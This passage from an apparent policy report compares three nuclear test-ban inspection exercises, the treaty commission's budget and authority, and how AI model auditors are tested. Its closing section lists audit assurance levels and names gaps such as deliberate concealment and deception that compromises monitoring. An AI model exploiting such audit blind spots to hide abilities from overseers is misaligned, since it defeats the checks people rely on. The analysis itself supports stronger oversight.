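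The Secretariat responds by rehearsing some of these steps separately. The April 2012 exercise covered the launch of an inspection, with limited time compression, and another that September covered arrival and departure. The organizers planned up to seven weeks for the Namibia exercise, longer than the one in Jordan but shorter than the basic 60-day inspection period. Separate rehearsals are a reasonable compromise, although they can miss problems that appear only when one tired group hands over to the next.

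### No individual grades and no clear pass mark

The four questions of 2012 were about the organization, not the competence of individual inspectors. Taking part in a successful exercise therefore gives an inspector experience but does not count as passing a test.

There is a decent argument for not grading individuals. MacLeod described the main goal as learning what needs fixing, and people report their own mistakes more readily when nobody is grading them. Many failures are also not one person's fault. In the first exercise of 2012, the equipment list went wrong largely because its database was not fully working, and a low mark for whoever prepared the list would not have fixed that.

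The lack of a clear pass mark is harder to defend. In 2012 the evaluators' plan included only a "possible scoring system", and the published aims for Namibia are to demonstrate and assess capabilities and find areas for improvement. No result would count as failure under these aims, because even an exercise that goes badly identifies areas for improvement.

Without a threshold, organizers can easily claim too much. According to Inter Press Service, Lassina Zerbo, then head of the Secretariat, said the exercise in Jordan had shown that it was "absolutely hopeless to try to hide a nuclear explosion from us". One exercise cannot show that, particularly when its organizers planted evidence for the inspectors to find. Ward Hawkins, who chaired the task force, was more careful. He expected the exercise to show that it was possible to catch a cheating state.

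Even a perfect record would prove little, because integrated exercises are so rare. If inspectors had only a 37 percent chance of solving each case, they would still solve three in a row about one time in 20. A pass mark would let governments compare one exercise with the next, though it would not change these odds. For example, it could require the team to find the site within a set time and report nothing false. But it would also give organizers a reason to write an easier case, so somebody other than the Secretariat would have to judge how difficult the scenario is.

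## What the exercises in Kazakhstan, Jordan and Namibia tested and found

The Secretariat has held three integrated field exercises in 18 years. In Kazakhstan in 2008, the scenario included no nuclear explosion, and the inspectors who looked for evidence of one reported finding none. In Jordan in 2014, inspectors traced a simulated explosion to one small area. The exercise in Namibia ended in November 2026, and the evaluators have not yet published their findings.

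| | Kazakhstan 2008 | Jordan 2014 | Namibia 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 1 to 25 September | 3 November to 9 December | 10 October to 20 November |
| Place | Former Semipalatinsk test site | Dead Sea region | Erongo region |
| Search area | 1,000 square km | Nearly 1,000 square km | About 900 square km |
| People | About 200 | Over 200, from 44 countries | About 250, from over 60 countries |
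| Equipment | About 50 tonnes | About 150 tonnes | About 150 tonnes |
| Reported cost | About $6 million | $10.3 million | N$150 million |
| Techniques used, out of 17 | 8 to 10 | 15 | Not yet published |
| Explosion in the scenario? | No | Yes | Not yet published |

The costs are only roughly comparable. The figure for Kazakhstan leaves out 672,000 euros from the European Union and equipment from eight states. The Namibian figure, from *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo* (Hartman, 2026), is very roughly 9 million US dollars. Some other numbers also vary between sources. *LANL Team Joins Jordan Field Exercise to Evaluate CTBT Development Progress* (Dillon and Tabirian, 2015) puts the equipment in Jordan at 120 tons.

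### Kazakhstan: a search with nothing to find

The scenario began with a magnitude 4.05 tremor in the invented state of Arcania on 22 August 2008, according to Arms Control Today's *Major Exercise Tests CTBT On-Site Inspections*. The tremor was in an area where Arcania had tested nuclear weapons in the 1970s and 1980s. Arcania said the tremor was an earthquake, but its neighbour Fiducia had its own information about suspicious activity there and requested an inspection. The scenario also included an unexplained release of radioactive caesium-137, according to CTBTO's *Integrated Field Exercise 2008 concludes successfully*.

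The exercise in Kazakhstan took place at Semipalatinsk, where the Soviet Union carried out 456 nuclear tests between 1949 and 1989, 340 of them underground. About 30 of the old boreholes lay inside the search area. The inspection team had 49 members, with at most 40 in the field at once. "We were pressed for time and extended for space," said the team leader, Wang Jun. The camp was at least four hours' drive from the nearest town, there were hardly any roads, and Kazakhstan allowed only six hours of fieldwork a day for safety reasons. The organizers had also cut the inspection to 23 days, with fieldwork on 17 of them.

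The inspectors set out 28 small groups of seismometers to detect aftershocks. Wang estimated that these covered 80 to 90 percent of the area. On 10 and 11 September the seismometers picked up and located several small blasts, each equivalent to a few kilograms of dynamite, apparently set off by local people at the edge of the area. This unplanned blind test is probably the best evidence from the exercise that an instrument worked, but it doesn't show that the team could have told the aftershocks of a nuclear explosion from those of an earthquake.

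The search went less well. The organizers had placed about a dozen suspicious objects and traces in the area, and the team's progress report of 12 September listed several: trucks beside a borehole where nobody was building anything, a patch of scraped ground, an orange trailer and tent with no obvious purpose, and a new concrete platform over another borehole. But the inspectors could not tell whether these formed a pattern. They picked three areas for closer study and refused to rule out others, which annoyed the Arcanian officials.

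In the second phase the inspectors used ground-penetrating radar, which reached about five metres down, and electrical methods, which reached several hundred. They also measured the Earth's magnetic field on foot and with a sensor hung from a helicopter. These instruments detected changes left by real underground nuclear tests, for example in the groundwater, in some cases more than 20 years after the explosion. The exercises in Jordan and Namibia could not check this, because nobody has exploded a nuclear weapon in either country. The search was still easier than a real one, because the inspectors could see many of the old boreholes and knew where to point the instruments.

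The evidence on radioactivity was much weaker, because the exercise controllers made up the laboratory results. The Kazakh hosts, possibly backed by the site's former operators in Russia, had not allowed inspectors to take soil samples or analyse air samples. The exercise therefore can't support Wang's later claim that the team would have found relevant radioactive substances if they had been present. The gamma radiation surveys were real, though, and they matched a survey from just before the exercise.

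By the end, the inspectors had found no evidence of a recent explosion, and CTBTO's account describes an earthquake as the most probable cause. They reached this conclusion largely by elimination. Johnson (2008), in *Despatch 2 from the CTBT Integrated Field Exercise in Arcania*, reported after the first week that the seismometers had recorded no aftershocks that fitted an earthquake either. Wang stressed that the team was presenting facts, not a verdict. According to Alaa Eldin, Ashimov and colleagues, in a collection of fellowship papers from CTBTO (2026), the scenario contained no nuclear explosion. Avoiding a false accusation on a site full of craters, debris and old contamination was an achievement, but a team with poor instruments would also have found nothing.

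### "Take it or leave it"

The hardest argument in Kazakhstan was about an area that Arcania had closed from the first day. Its officials said they were clearing unexploded ammunition from a firing range there, and they banned flights over the area. After several rounds of negotiation, they let the inspectors fly across with gamma detectors but without cameras or binoculars. Johnson, who was on one of these flights, reports that there was talk of fixing blinds to the helicopter's windows.

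On 15 September Arcania announced that the clearance was finished and that the area was open. At the same meeting it declared a restricted site, two kilometres by two, in the middle of the area, and told the inspectors to stay 500 metres away from the site on three sides and to use only certain routes. The treaty allows the restricted site but not the extra limits, since inspectors may work up to the boundary. John Walker, a British disarmament expert who was playing Arcania's chief negotiator, told the inspectors that the terms were not negotiable. Wang rejected them and announced that the team would pack up the next day.

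That evening Wang consulted the person playing the Director-General by teleconference, then offered Walker a compromise of one more flight with gamma detectors, this time over the restricted site. Walker accepted. The flight could check for radioactivity only at the surface. The inspectors kept the inspection going, apparently by giving up some of the ground access the treaty gave them.

Other disputes exposed gaps in the rules. The states had agreed on a 174-page test manual for the exercise, much shorter than their main draft, which had reached 766 pages by 2005. Players still argued over whether Arcania could comment on the progress report before it went to Vienna. They also could not agree whether to delete only the item or all the data from the mission when inspectors accidentally recorded something outside their mandate. Some states had wanted to ban satellite navigation because it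 could reveal the exact location of secret sites, but that worry turned out to be exaggerated, and the inspectors used it throughout without trouble.

### An action plan and three rehearsals

A team of ten outside experts and Secretariat staff evaluated the Kazakhstan exercise and expected its observations to fill several hundred pages. The exercise had many practical problems. Wind, rain and cold delayed the camp's setup and the first flight. Impurities in the local diesel stopped the modern computer-controlled generators and cut off the camp's electricity, while rugged Kazakh generators ran without difficulty. States had donated some of the instruments shortly before the exercise, so inspectors had to learn to use them in the field.

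The Secretariat carried out an action plan for improving inspections, which ended with a second integrated exercise to measure progress. Before that exercise, it tested particular methods and sensors in Austria, Finland, Hungary and Jordan from 2009, according to the Arms Control Association. It then rehearsed the phases of an inspection separately in three build-up exercises. Sweeney records the participants' assessments of the first two.

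The April 2012 exercise covered the launch of an inspection and took place mostly at headquarters. Staff chose a team, packed and certified equipment and drafted an inspection plan, but generally did not call up or transport people. In September 2012 more than 90 participants took 65 tonnes of equipment to a base in Austria, put up 17 tents and practised arriving and leaving over seven working days. Participants found considerable progress since 2008 in logistics and planning. They were less satisfied with health and safety, and with how the team checked its equipment at the base.

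Nobody took measurements in September, so the players had no field data for their preliminary findings. The exercise in May and June 2013 was meant to fill this gap with 12 days of inspection work. The organizers left themselves almost 18 months to correct any faults before the exercise in Jordan.

Rehearsing the phases separately first made sense. In Kazakhstan, participants had dealt with problems with the weather, generators, paperwork and an uncooperative host all at once, so it was hard to tell afterwards which had slowed the inspection. A smaller exercise costs less and makes the cause of a failure easier to find. But three good rehearsals of separate phases don't guarantee that a team can run the whole inspection, so the Secretariat still needed the full exercise in Jordan.

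### Jordan: one area out of more than twenty

In the Jordan exercise, the accused state, Maridia, was guilty. The search area near the Dead Sea ranged from about 420 metres below sea level to 1,854 metres above it, so inspectors had to work in steep mountains as well as flat desert. ElGabry's *Broadening the Impact of OSI Exercises and Field Tests* gives the exercise's length as 37 days, which probably includes setting up and packing as well as the 30-day inspection.

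The team leader, Gregor Malich, described the search in CTBTO's *Largest-ever CTBT on-site inspection exercise concludes successfully* (2014). The inspectors began with satellite images and archives, then flew over the area, set out seismometers, and surveyed the ground by eye and with radiation detectors. They narrowed the search to more than 20 areas, which they called polygons, to examine closely. In one, they found radioactive substances indicating a nuclear explosion, and geophysical measurements there were consistent with a recent underground explosion.

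This was a much clearer success than the Kazakhstan exercise. A random choice among the polygons would have been right less than 5 percent of the time, so the inspectors probably didn't succeed by luck. But because controllers had added the radioactive gases at the base, the result is better evidence that the team reasoned well than that it could detect a real explosion.

Expert observers thought the inspectors could have been faster. The team might have dropped some polygons sooner if it had reviewed its data more thoroughly, and it might have found the iodine-131 earlier if it had taken more samples. Iodine-131 has a half-life of about eight days, so an eight-day delay leaves about half as much to find. The inspectors also underestimated how long it took to drive around the area, which delayed their missions.

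Some problems had little to do with nuclear science. The team needed permission from landowners and local people before it could install instruments, and it had to leave some instruments unattended. One inspector took a sample without first asking Maridia's representatives, who could have asked for the inspector to leave. A momentary mistake like this could give a guilty state a reason to reject everything the team found at that spot.

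Walker, who now led the evaluation team, said that the exercise had been successful on its own terms and had clearly improved on Kazakhstan and the three build-up exercises. Success on its own terms was a modest standard, because the exercise had no pass mark. Gordon MacLeod, who had managed the exercise, compared Kazakhstan to a drive around the block and Jordan to the Autobahn, according to Inter Press Service's *Searching for Evidence of a Nuclear Test* (2014). Neither man was a complete outsider. Walker had played an Arcanian official who obstructed the inspectors in Kazakhstan in September 2008, so he knew better than almost anyone what had gone wrong there, but he also belonged to the small group of experts who take turns running, playing and judging these exercises.

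### How many of the techniques have inspectors really used?

The treaty lists 17 inspection techniques. CTBTO's count of 15 used in Jordan is correct but generous. In 2025 Summers and Bramnik, who work for the Secretariat, compared the techniques inspectors had used in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014 with those that would be available in Namibia. The table lists nine of them.

| Technique | Kazakhstan 2008 | Jordan 2014 | Available for Namibia 2026 |
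|---|---|---|---|
| Visual observation | Used, but ground methods not developed | Used, with better ground methods | Fully |
| Gamma radiation | Limited use | Fully used | Fully |
| Radioactive xenon | Not used | Used fully or partly | Fully |
| Argon-37 | Demonstration only | Used fully or partly | Analysis elsewhere only; field equipment in development |
| Listening for aftershocks | 30 stations | 50 stations | Fully, with data sent from the field |
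| Active seismic surveys | Not used | Partly used | Fully |
| Gravity mapping | Not used | Fully used | Fully |
| Resonance seismometry | Not used | Not used | Partly; no means of processing the data |
| Drilling | Not used | Not used | As a concept only |

Of the 15 techniques in Jordan, Summers and Bramnik list eight as fully used, and video, active seismic surveys and electrical measurements as partly used. Their entries for the other four don't make clear whether inspectors used them fully. For Kazakhstan, Alaa Eldin and colleagues give eight techniques and Arms Control Today gives ten, perhaps because the higher number includes the argon demonstration and some partial electrical measurements.

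The Secretariat also depended heavily on governments for equipment. In Jordan, states helped with the gamma, xenon, argon, infrared and magnetic measurements. This works for an exercise with years of notice, but in a real inspection the team has only days to get ready, and the state that owns the best xenon detector might be the accuser or an ally of the accused. For Namibia, the Secretariat planned to hire the airborne magnetic equipment and the vibration source for active seismic surveys. A contractor is less likely to refuse for political reasons, but it would have to deliver just as quickly.

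### Three faults, followed from one exercise to the next

Problems with the camp in Kazakhstan led to the clearest improvement. The Secretariat developed containers that fit into cargo aircraft and let inspectors use generators, sensors and other equipment straight from the container, without first unpacking everything into tents. It tried a new base design in September 2012 and took the containers to Jordan two years later. Alaa Eldin and colleagues conclude that this solved the logistical problems of 2008. That is true of the problems at the base, but the delays in Jordan came from journeys between the base and the search sites.

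The health and safety weaknesses of September 2012 also seem to have been corrected before the Jordan exercise, since CTBTO reported no health or security incident there. But Jordan had no old nuclear contamination, so decontamination was tested hardest in Kazakhstan.

Inspectors took longer to get better at narrowing the search, and the problem is only partly fixed. In Kazakhstan they had a list of odd objects but no good way to interpret them together. The Secretariat responded by developing the search logic and the computer system that links field data to planning, and it designed the 2013 exercise to test whether a team could search methodically. The inspectors in Jordan then narrowed 1,000 square kilometres to one site. But the leader of the Maridian team complained that it was hard to keep up with all the data, and analysts often looked at measurements only after a mission had ended,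 when it was too late to redirect it.

In Namibia, the seismometers could send their data from the field to the base. This should speed up the analysis, and it should also help with problems like the gnawed cables in Jordan, because people at the base can see the same day that a sensor has stopped sending data. It would be especially useful for the evaluators to report whether the inspectors made faster decisions as a result.

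Corrections can be slow, as with the detection of argon-37, a gas that few things other than a nuclear explosion produce. Matjaž Prah, who led the radionuclide work in Kazakhstan, called it "something like a smoking gun". Inspectors there drilled holes a metre deep, pumped air from the soil into large plastic bags and drove it to a detector that China had developed to fit on a small truck. They praised the detector, but eighteen years later the Secretariat still didn't have its own field detector ready and planned to have argon samples analysed elsewhere.

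Argon-37 lasts longer than xenon-133, so a few days in transit would not ruin a sample. But when a sample leaves the country, more people handle it and the inspected state has more grounds for dispute. Planners also get the result later, losing time they might have used to send a team back to the right place. The xenon equipment, absent in 2008, was fully available in 2026, so inspectors can now measure xenon on site.

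### Namibia: the first exercise in twelve years

Namibia took over as host after Sri Lanka withdrew. CTBTO (2025) gave the dates as 10 October to 20 November, while Namib Times' *Nuclear Monitoring Exercise Puts Erongo in Global Spotlight* (2026) gave a start date of 5 October, perhaps because it included the preparations. The inspectors entered the country at Walvis Bay and set up base in the nearby coastal town of Swakopmund. Staff in Vienna and at the Secretariat's test centre in Seibersdorf supported them.

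The search area stretched from the Khan River past the Rössing uranium mine to the Valencia project. It was a good choice because parts of the region have naturally uranium-rich soil, which creates many radiation hot spots unrelated to a bomb, and mining leaves fresh roads, heaps of rock and heavy vehicles that would look suspicious anywhere else. Many of these innocent sources of suspicion were still active, unlike the old boreholes at Semipalatinsk.

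According to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026), the participants included surrogate inspectors, other national experts, Secretariat staff and external evaluators. Robert Floyd confirmed to Kommersant that Russians were among them. In a provisional 2025 breakdown, a quarter of the participants came from North America and western Europe and a tenth from Africa. About 80 ambassadors, officials and other visitors were due to watch some of the fieldwork in late October.

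Unlike in Jordan, the organizers in Namibia used no explosives and generated the data artificially, according to Namib Times. This is safer and lets them choose exactly what each instrument should show. But the seismologists had no surprise like the one their colleagues had in Kazakhstan, unless blasting at a mine caused one.

The base was also less demanding than the one on the Kazakh steppe. Swakopmund has fuel, hotels and shops, and the Secretariat arranged accommodation by contract. This was a plausible setting, since an inspection could take place near a town, but the exercise probably showed little about whether the generators and containers would work four hours from the nearest mechanic. The desert was still hard on people and vehicles, and coastal fog can reach far inland, where it might delay flights and hide the ground from observers.

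The Secretariat prepared less for Namibia than for Jordan, holding one build-up exercise, in Hungary in 2024, instead of three. It followed up the findings from Hungary and, applying a sensible lesson from 2008, planned field tests of aircraft, communications and data links in Namibia so that basic faults would show up before 250 people arrived. But the leader of the control team in Jordan had said that even the inspectors there would have benefited from more build-up exercises. With only one before Namibia, and twelve years since the last full exercise, many of the participants had probably never worked on anything of this size.

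Floyd told Kommersant in mid-November, while the exercise was still under way, that everything looked very realistic. His remark is encouraging about the scenario but is not evidence about the inspectors. After Jordan, Walker gave a preliminary verdict on the closing day, but the full analysis was due to take a year, so the detailed findings from Namibia may not be ready until late 2027. They will be most useful if they include how long the team took to reach the right place, which false leads it followed, and how many of the available techniques it needed.

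### What nobody has tried

No inspection team has drilled in an exercise. One hole would have cost several million dollars, at least a third of the budget for the Kazakhstan exercise, and drilling into an old nuclear test site could bring up contamination. Alaa Eldin and colleagues argue that leaving out drilling is not a drawback, because it would be the last resort in a real inspection. This seems too relaxed, because inspectors would reach that point only when everything else had left room for doubt, and a radioactive sample from the explosion cavity would be the strongest proof they could get. A team that had never positioned a drilling rig or negotiated where to put it would have to learn during a highly disputed inspection. Practising every step except the drilling itself would be a cheap way to start.

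Obstruction is harder to reproduce in an exercise. Walker's Arcanians were convincing, but they wanted the exercise to continue, and the compromise came within a day. A government that had really tested a bomb could let the inspectors leave and blame them for it. A host had real secrets to protect only once, in Kazakhstan in 2008. It banned soil sampling, and the organizers got around the ban by inventing the results. Real inspectors would have had to report that they had no samples and leave other governments to argue about why.

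Each exercise also took place on land inside a single country. The treaty allows inspections at sea beyond any state's control, but its rules for them are much less detailed. Inspectors there would have no inspected state to negotiate with and nobody to provide helicopters, food or a base. Alaa Eldin and colleagues suggest an underwater explosion as the scenario for a future exercise.

They also propose two exercises at old nuclear test sites, one at Novaya Zemlya in Russia and one in Nevada. These would come closest to filling the other gaps. The inspectors could try their instruments on the traces of real explosions, as they did at Semipalatinsk, and they would deal with officials who have real secrets to guard. Both governments would have to consent, and in late 2026 they were trading accusations about nuclear testing.

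## Authority, money and consent before the treaty is in force

Until the treaty is in force, it cannot oblige a state to admit an inspector, host an exercise or keep a monitoring station running. The Secretariat depends instead on a resolution the signatory states adopted in 1996, on their annual payments and on the permission of individual governments. The resolution has lasted, but the payments and permissions have been less reliable.

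### A commission created by resolution

The signatories met in New York on 19 November 1996, eight weeks after the treaty opened for signature, and set up the Preparatory Commission. Under CTBTO's *Resolution Establishing the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization* (1996), every state that signs the treaty becomes a member, with a vote and a share of the costs, whether or not it ratifies. The United States, China and Russia therefore have the same formal standing in the Commission as states that have ratified. The founders of an AI treaty could use the same arrangement to start work once states have signed, before they ratify.

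The Commission counts as an international organization, so it can make agreements with governments. It appoints the Executive Secretary, currently Robert Floyd, who heads the Secretariat. All staff must come from signatory states. In July 2025, the CTBTO had 340 staff from 92 countries.

| Matter | What the Commission can do now | What has to wait for entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| Stations and data centre | Build, test and provisionally run them | Formal commissioning |
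| Inspection manual | Draft it | Approval by the parties |
| Inspectors | Train surrogates | Official nomination and acceptance |
| Inspection equipment | Buy and test it | Use in a real inspection |
| On-site inspection | Rehearse one where a host agrees | Carry one out |
| A suspicious event | Send data and analysis to signatories | Formal clarification and a vote on an inspection |

The resolution allows "provisional operation as necessary" of the stations and the data centre, and almost three decades of monitoring have relied on that phrase. The paragraph on inspections has no similar provision and covers only a manual, a list of equipment, a training programme, and the purchase and testing of instruments. The difference is understandable, since a station's host has agreed to have it, while an inspection is aimed at a state that another state has accused. The Commission also has no power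 to rule on whether anyone has broken the treaty.

The Commission's role in ratification has grown. Under the resolution, it must follow the progress of ratification and give states legal and technical advice if they ask. CTBTO now describes promoting signature and ratification as one of the Commission's two main activities.

The Commission will exist until the parties finish their first conference, when it must hand over its assets, debts and duties to the permanent organization. The resolution sets no other end date. This has protected the work, because hostile governments have never had a renewal vote at which to demand concessions. It also means the members have never had to decide whether a provisional arrangement still makes sense after thirty years.

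Members of the Preparatory Commission are supposed to decide everything by consensus. If they can't, the chairman must delay the vote for 24 hours and keep seeking consensus, after which a two-thirds majority can decide a matter of substance. *First Preparatory Commission Meeting of the CTBTO* (Johnson, 1996) reports that members suspended the first session on 22 November because they could not agree on a budget, a structure or personnel. The CTBTO's official record attributes the suspension to a lack of time. Members met again in Geneva in March 1997, and the Secretariat opened in Vienna on 17 March.

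### Who pays and who is behind

The Commission budgets partly in dollars and partly in euros. Its approved budget for 2025 was $139.31 million, counting one euro as one dollar, or about $149 million at the July 2025 exchange rate. The budgets from 1997 to 2025 total about $3.15 billion at that rate, and around 80 percent of it went to verification. Installing and upgrading stations took only 18 percent, so building the network has cost much less than running it, analysing its data and preparing for inspections.

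States divide the cost according to the United Nations scale of assessments, adjusted because a few UN members have not signed the treaty. *Regular Programme Contributions* (2026), from the UN's food agency, FAO, roughly shows the shares because FAO uses a similar scale. The payment records in the table come from CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026), which covers the end of 2025, and from CTBTO's list of 23 August 2026.

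| State | Approximate share | Ratified? | 2025 dues paid by 31 December | 2026 dues paid by 23 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22% | No | In part | None |
| China | 20% | No | In full | In part |
| Japan | 7% | Yes | In full | In full |
| Germany | 6% | Yes | In full | In full |
| United Kingdom | 4% | Yes | In full | In full |
| France | 4% | Yes | In full | In full |

Two states that have not ratified the treaty are thus responsible for about two-fifths of its budget. Failure to ratify is a poor guide to whether a state pays. China's part payment in August 2026 is not alarming, because it paid in full for the previous year. Russia has the same record. Egypt and Israel, which also have not ratified, paid in full for both years. Iran appears on neither list.

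The American arrears matter. At the end of 2025, 104 states had paid their dues for the year in full, 20 had paid in part and 63 had paid nothing. The Commission had collected about 84 percent of its dues, down from about 95 percent of the dollar portion and 93 percent of the euro portion a year earlier. Roughly $22 million remained unpaid, and the American share of the dues is large enough to account for most of it.

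A state that has not paid in full within 365 days of receiving the bill loses its vote, unless the Commission accepts that the cause was beyond its control. The United States lost its vote this way in May 2007, when it owed $38 million, according to The Washington Times (2007). Officials in Vienna warned that they could not complete the network without the money and that other countries might follow the US example. If the balance for 2025 is still unpaid, the United States has probably lost its vote again. The penalty is mild because the Commission tries to decide by consensus, and it matters even less to a government that has lost interest.

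Bringing the treaty into force would not fix this. The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997, yet *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that the organization enforcing it lacks a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because of missing American payments. The organization may have to pause destroying banned munitions in Syria. The United States also owed the FAO money for 2026 and earlier years. The arrears in Vienna probably reflect the US government's attitude to international organizations more than particular hostility to the test ban.

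### Flat budgets and gifts

In late 2025 the Commission adopted zero nominal growth for 2026 and 2027, which keeps the budget at its 2025 level with no adjustment for inflation. The total for 2026 is $139.31 million. If prices rose by 3 percent a year, the same sum would buy almost 6 percent less in 2027 than in 2025.

A cash surplus has softened the effect of falling collection rates. The Commission had $26.1 million left over from 2022 and 2023, which belonged to the member states. They gave up $12.4 million of it, and $9.9 million of that went towards keeping the stations in working order. Another surplus of that size looks unlikely while collection rates are falling.

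The network has little room for budget cuts. In 2024, certified primary seismic stations supplied on average 87.8 percent of their data, although the specifications call for 98 percent. Auxiliary seismic stations supplied 84.1 percent. Lack of money is only one cause of the missing data, alongside power outages and broken cables, but funding determines how soon someone replaces a failing part.

*EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the European Union was concerned about zero growth and urged states to pay their arrears. At the Commission's sixty-sixth session, the EU had already asked the Secretariat how it planned to handle the financial situation. Members had not yet agreed on an update to the 2027 budget.

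Voluntary contributions fill some of the gaps. Thirteen states gave money, equipment or staff in 2025. The European Union has given more than €36 million since 2006, on top of its members' dues. That averages under €2 million a year, which is small next to the budget, but it pays for things the budget mostly leaves out, such as help for auxiliary seismic stations in poorer countries.

Donors also choose what to support. The United States was among the thirteen, even as it fell behind on its dues. The data centre is building its new system for analysing seismic, underwater and infrasound data on software that the American government donated, which saves the Secretariat years of work. But a government can stop a gift without owing anything, and a budget that relies on gifts will tend to go towards whatever interests the donors.

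The treaty gives states one reason to pay before it enters into force. The permanent organization must deduct a state's contributions to the Commission "in an appropriate way" from what that state later owes (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). After thirty years of payments, the total would be very large, and the treaty sets no schedule for deducting it. Allowing large deductions early could leave the new organization short of cash in its first years.

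### What a host can refuse

The Commission negotiates a facility agreement or a less formal arrangement with each state that hosts a station or laboratory. These agreements and arrangements give the Commission's staff legal protection, set out who may maintain or upgrade the equipment, and exempt shipments from taxes and customs duties. By the end of 2025, 50 of the 89 host states had signed one, and 42 of these were in force. The totals were the same in the Commission's July 2023 count, so there has been little or no net progress since then, although Indonesia's agreement took effect in 2025.

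More than half of the host states, 47, therefore have no agreement in force. Only 30 of the 337 facilities lack a certificate, so many of these states must host certified ones. Stations can work without an agreement as long as the government cooperates. But when equipment breaks, the lack of an agreement can delay repairs, and a replacement detector held at customs for two months can leave a station without data for that long. The Secretariat handled 381 shipments in 2025, most of them to countries with monitoring facilities.

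Even a signed agreement would not settle whether a state must keep sending data in a crisis. When several Russian stations stopped sending data in 2019, Russia's deputy foreign minister could say that sending it was voluntary because the treaty's obligations did not yet apply.

Exercises also need a host country's consent, which the Secretariat can lose after preparations have begun. In June 2022 the Commission approved a programme that was to end with an integrated field exercise in 2025, and the Secretariat prepared to hold it in Sri Lanka. In February 2025 Sri Lanka announced that it could no longer host the exercise. The Commission approved negotiations with Namibia in May, and the exercise moved to 2026.

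Losing only a year was a good result, since the organizers had to find a new site, negotiate new agreements and plan transport to another continent. They could do so because Namibia was willing to host. Nothing suggests that Sri Lanka was turning against the treaty, and it had paid its 2026 dues in full by August. But inspectors who had already waited eleven years for a full exercise had to wait another year. A permanent test site would reduce the risk of such a delay, though it would still need the consent of a host government.

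### Preparing without a treaty in force

Supporters argue that this work restrains nuclear testing even though the treaty is not in force. In 2025 the European Union told the conference on entry into force that the network's data help deter violations and had let governments respond quickly to North Korea's tests. In CTBTO's annual report, Floyd credits the treaty and its verification system with contributing to a powerful norm and describes the people involved as a global community. About 2,000 authorized users in 153 states have access to the data. Since 1999 the Secretariat has trained more than 12,700 station operators and technical staff from national data centres.

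Thirty years of experience support part of this. Nearly all states have stopped testing, but the network can't be the main reason. The United States and China stopped before the Secretariat opened, and India and Pakistan stopped about a year after. The network also did not deter North Korea, which tested six times while the stations recorded the explosions.

The claim about a quick and informed response is stronger. Data from 22 stations helped to locate North Korea's first test, and data from 189 helped to locate the sixth. The area where the explosion had probably taken place was 880 square kilometres for the first test and 109 for the sixth, though the sixth explosion was also far more powerful and therefore easier to locate. Even the larger area is within the size limit for an inspection, so inspectors would have known where to go.

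One objection is that preparation removes a reason to ratify. This must be true to some extent, because a signatory already receives the data, has a vote and can send its experts for training. In 2016 the UN Security Council called on the eight states then holding up the treaty to ratify it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026). There have been nine since Russia withdrew its ratification, so a better network has not brought entry into force any closer.

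But holding back the data would probably not have helped. The United States and Russia have their own means of detecting foreign tests, so the loss would mainly have hurt small states, most of which have ratified. The holdouts also host stations and pay dues, so excluding them until they ratified would have left large gaps in the network and the budget. India and Pakistan never signed and so have no vote in the Commission, but this has not persuaded them to join.

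The lack of inspections is a more serious objection, and some of the treaty's firmest supporters make it. In a joint statement with other groups in May 2026, the Arms Control Association said that the treaty's full benefits, including short-notice inspections, depend on its entry into force. That September, the association's director, Daryl Kimball, warned that very small tests might otherwise escape detection, or that one state might accuse another of cheating with no way to settle the dispute.

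VCDNP (2026), a research centre in Vienna, reports that the American accusations of February 2026 were aimed at Russia as well as China. The United States cannot request an inspection of either country until it and the eight other states whose ratification is still required have ratified the treaty. The three integrated exercises and the roster of trained people therefore make no difference to the dispute, though they would have allowed an inspection to start faster if the treaty had been in force.

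Kimball recommends that the five nuclear-armed members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty agree on voluntary measures at their former test sites. The Arms Control Association and other groups proposed this in 2005, when some governments dismissed it as premature. Two decades later, it seems the most practical way to investigate suspicions about very small tests, and it needs far fewer signatures than entry into force. But the state under suspicion would have to agree, and could withdraw its consent as easily as Sri Lanka did.

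## How AI model auditors are tested today

AI auditors already examine models that millions of people use, but researchers have only recently begun to measure how well auditors find hidden flaws. The test-ban Secretariat, by contrast, prepares its inspectors thoroughly but cannot send them on a real inspection.

Demand for audits is growing quickly. In September 2026 more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter asking all leading AI companies to let independent evaluators work inside them. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators, amid doubts about the science and the evaluators' independence. According to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026),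 California and dozens of countries want to make AI audits mandatory.

### What an auditor can see

An auditor usually starts from a claim, for example that a model cannot help a novice build a biological weapon, and looks for evidence against it. How much evidence the auditor can find depends heavily on access.

An auditor with black-box access can only send the model questions and read its answers. A cooperative company may also provide several versions of the model and switch off the filters that block dangerous requests. White-box access adds the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text). The auditor can then search for signs of something missing from the model's answers, or retrain a copy to see what it can do. With training data and company records, the auditor can also check what the model learned from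 and whether the company ran the tests it reports.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, combine access, time and independence into four levels of assurance. The costs are loose estimates.

| Level | Time and access | Could detect | Would miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks; questions and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Abilities that take skill to bring out; deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
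| 2, moderate | Months; some model internals, logs and staff interviews | Careless safety work; selective reporting of results | Undisclosed models; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Years; full access to models and records | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous; independent teams and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

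In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered level 1 achievable and expected level 2 to be achievable by mid-2026. They thought level 4, which they call "treaty-grade", might be possible in late 2027 if significant investment began soon. Today's auditors therefore work well below the level that an agreement between rival states might require.

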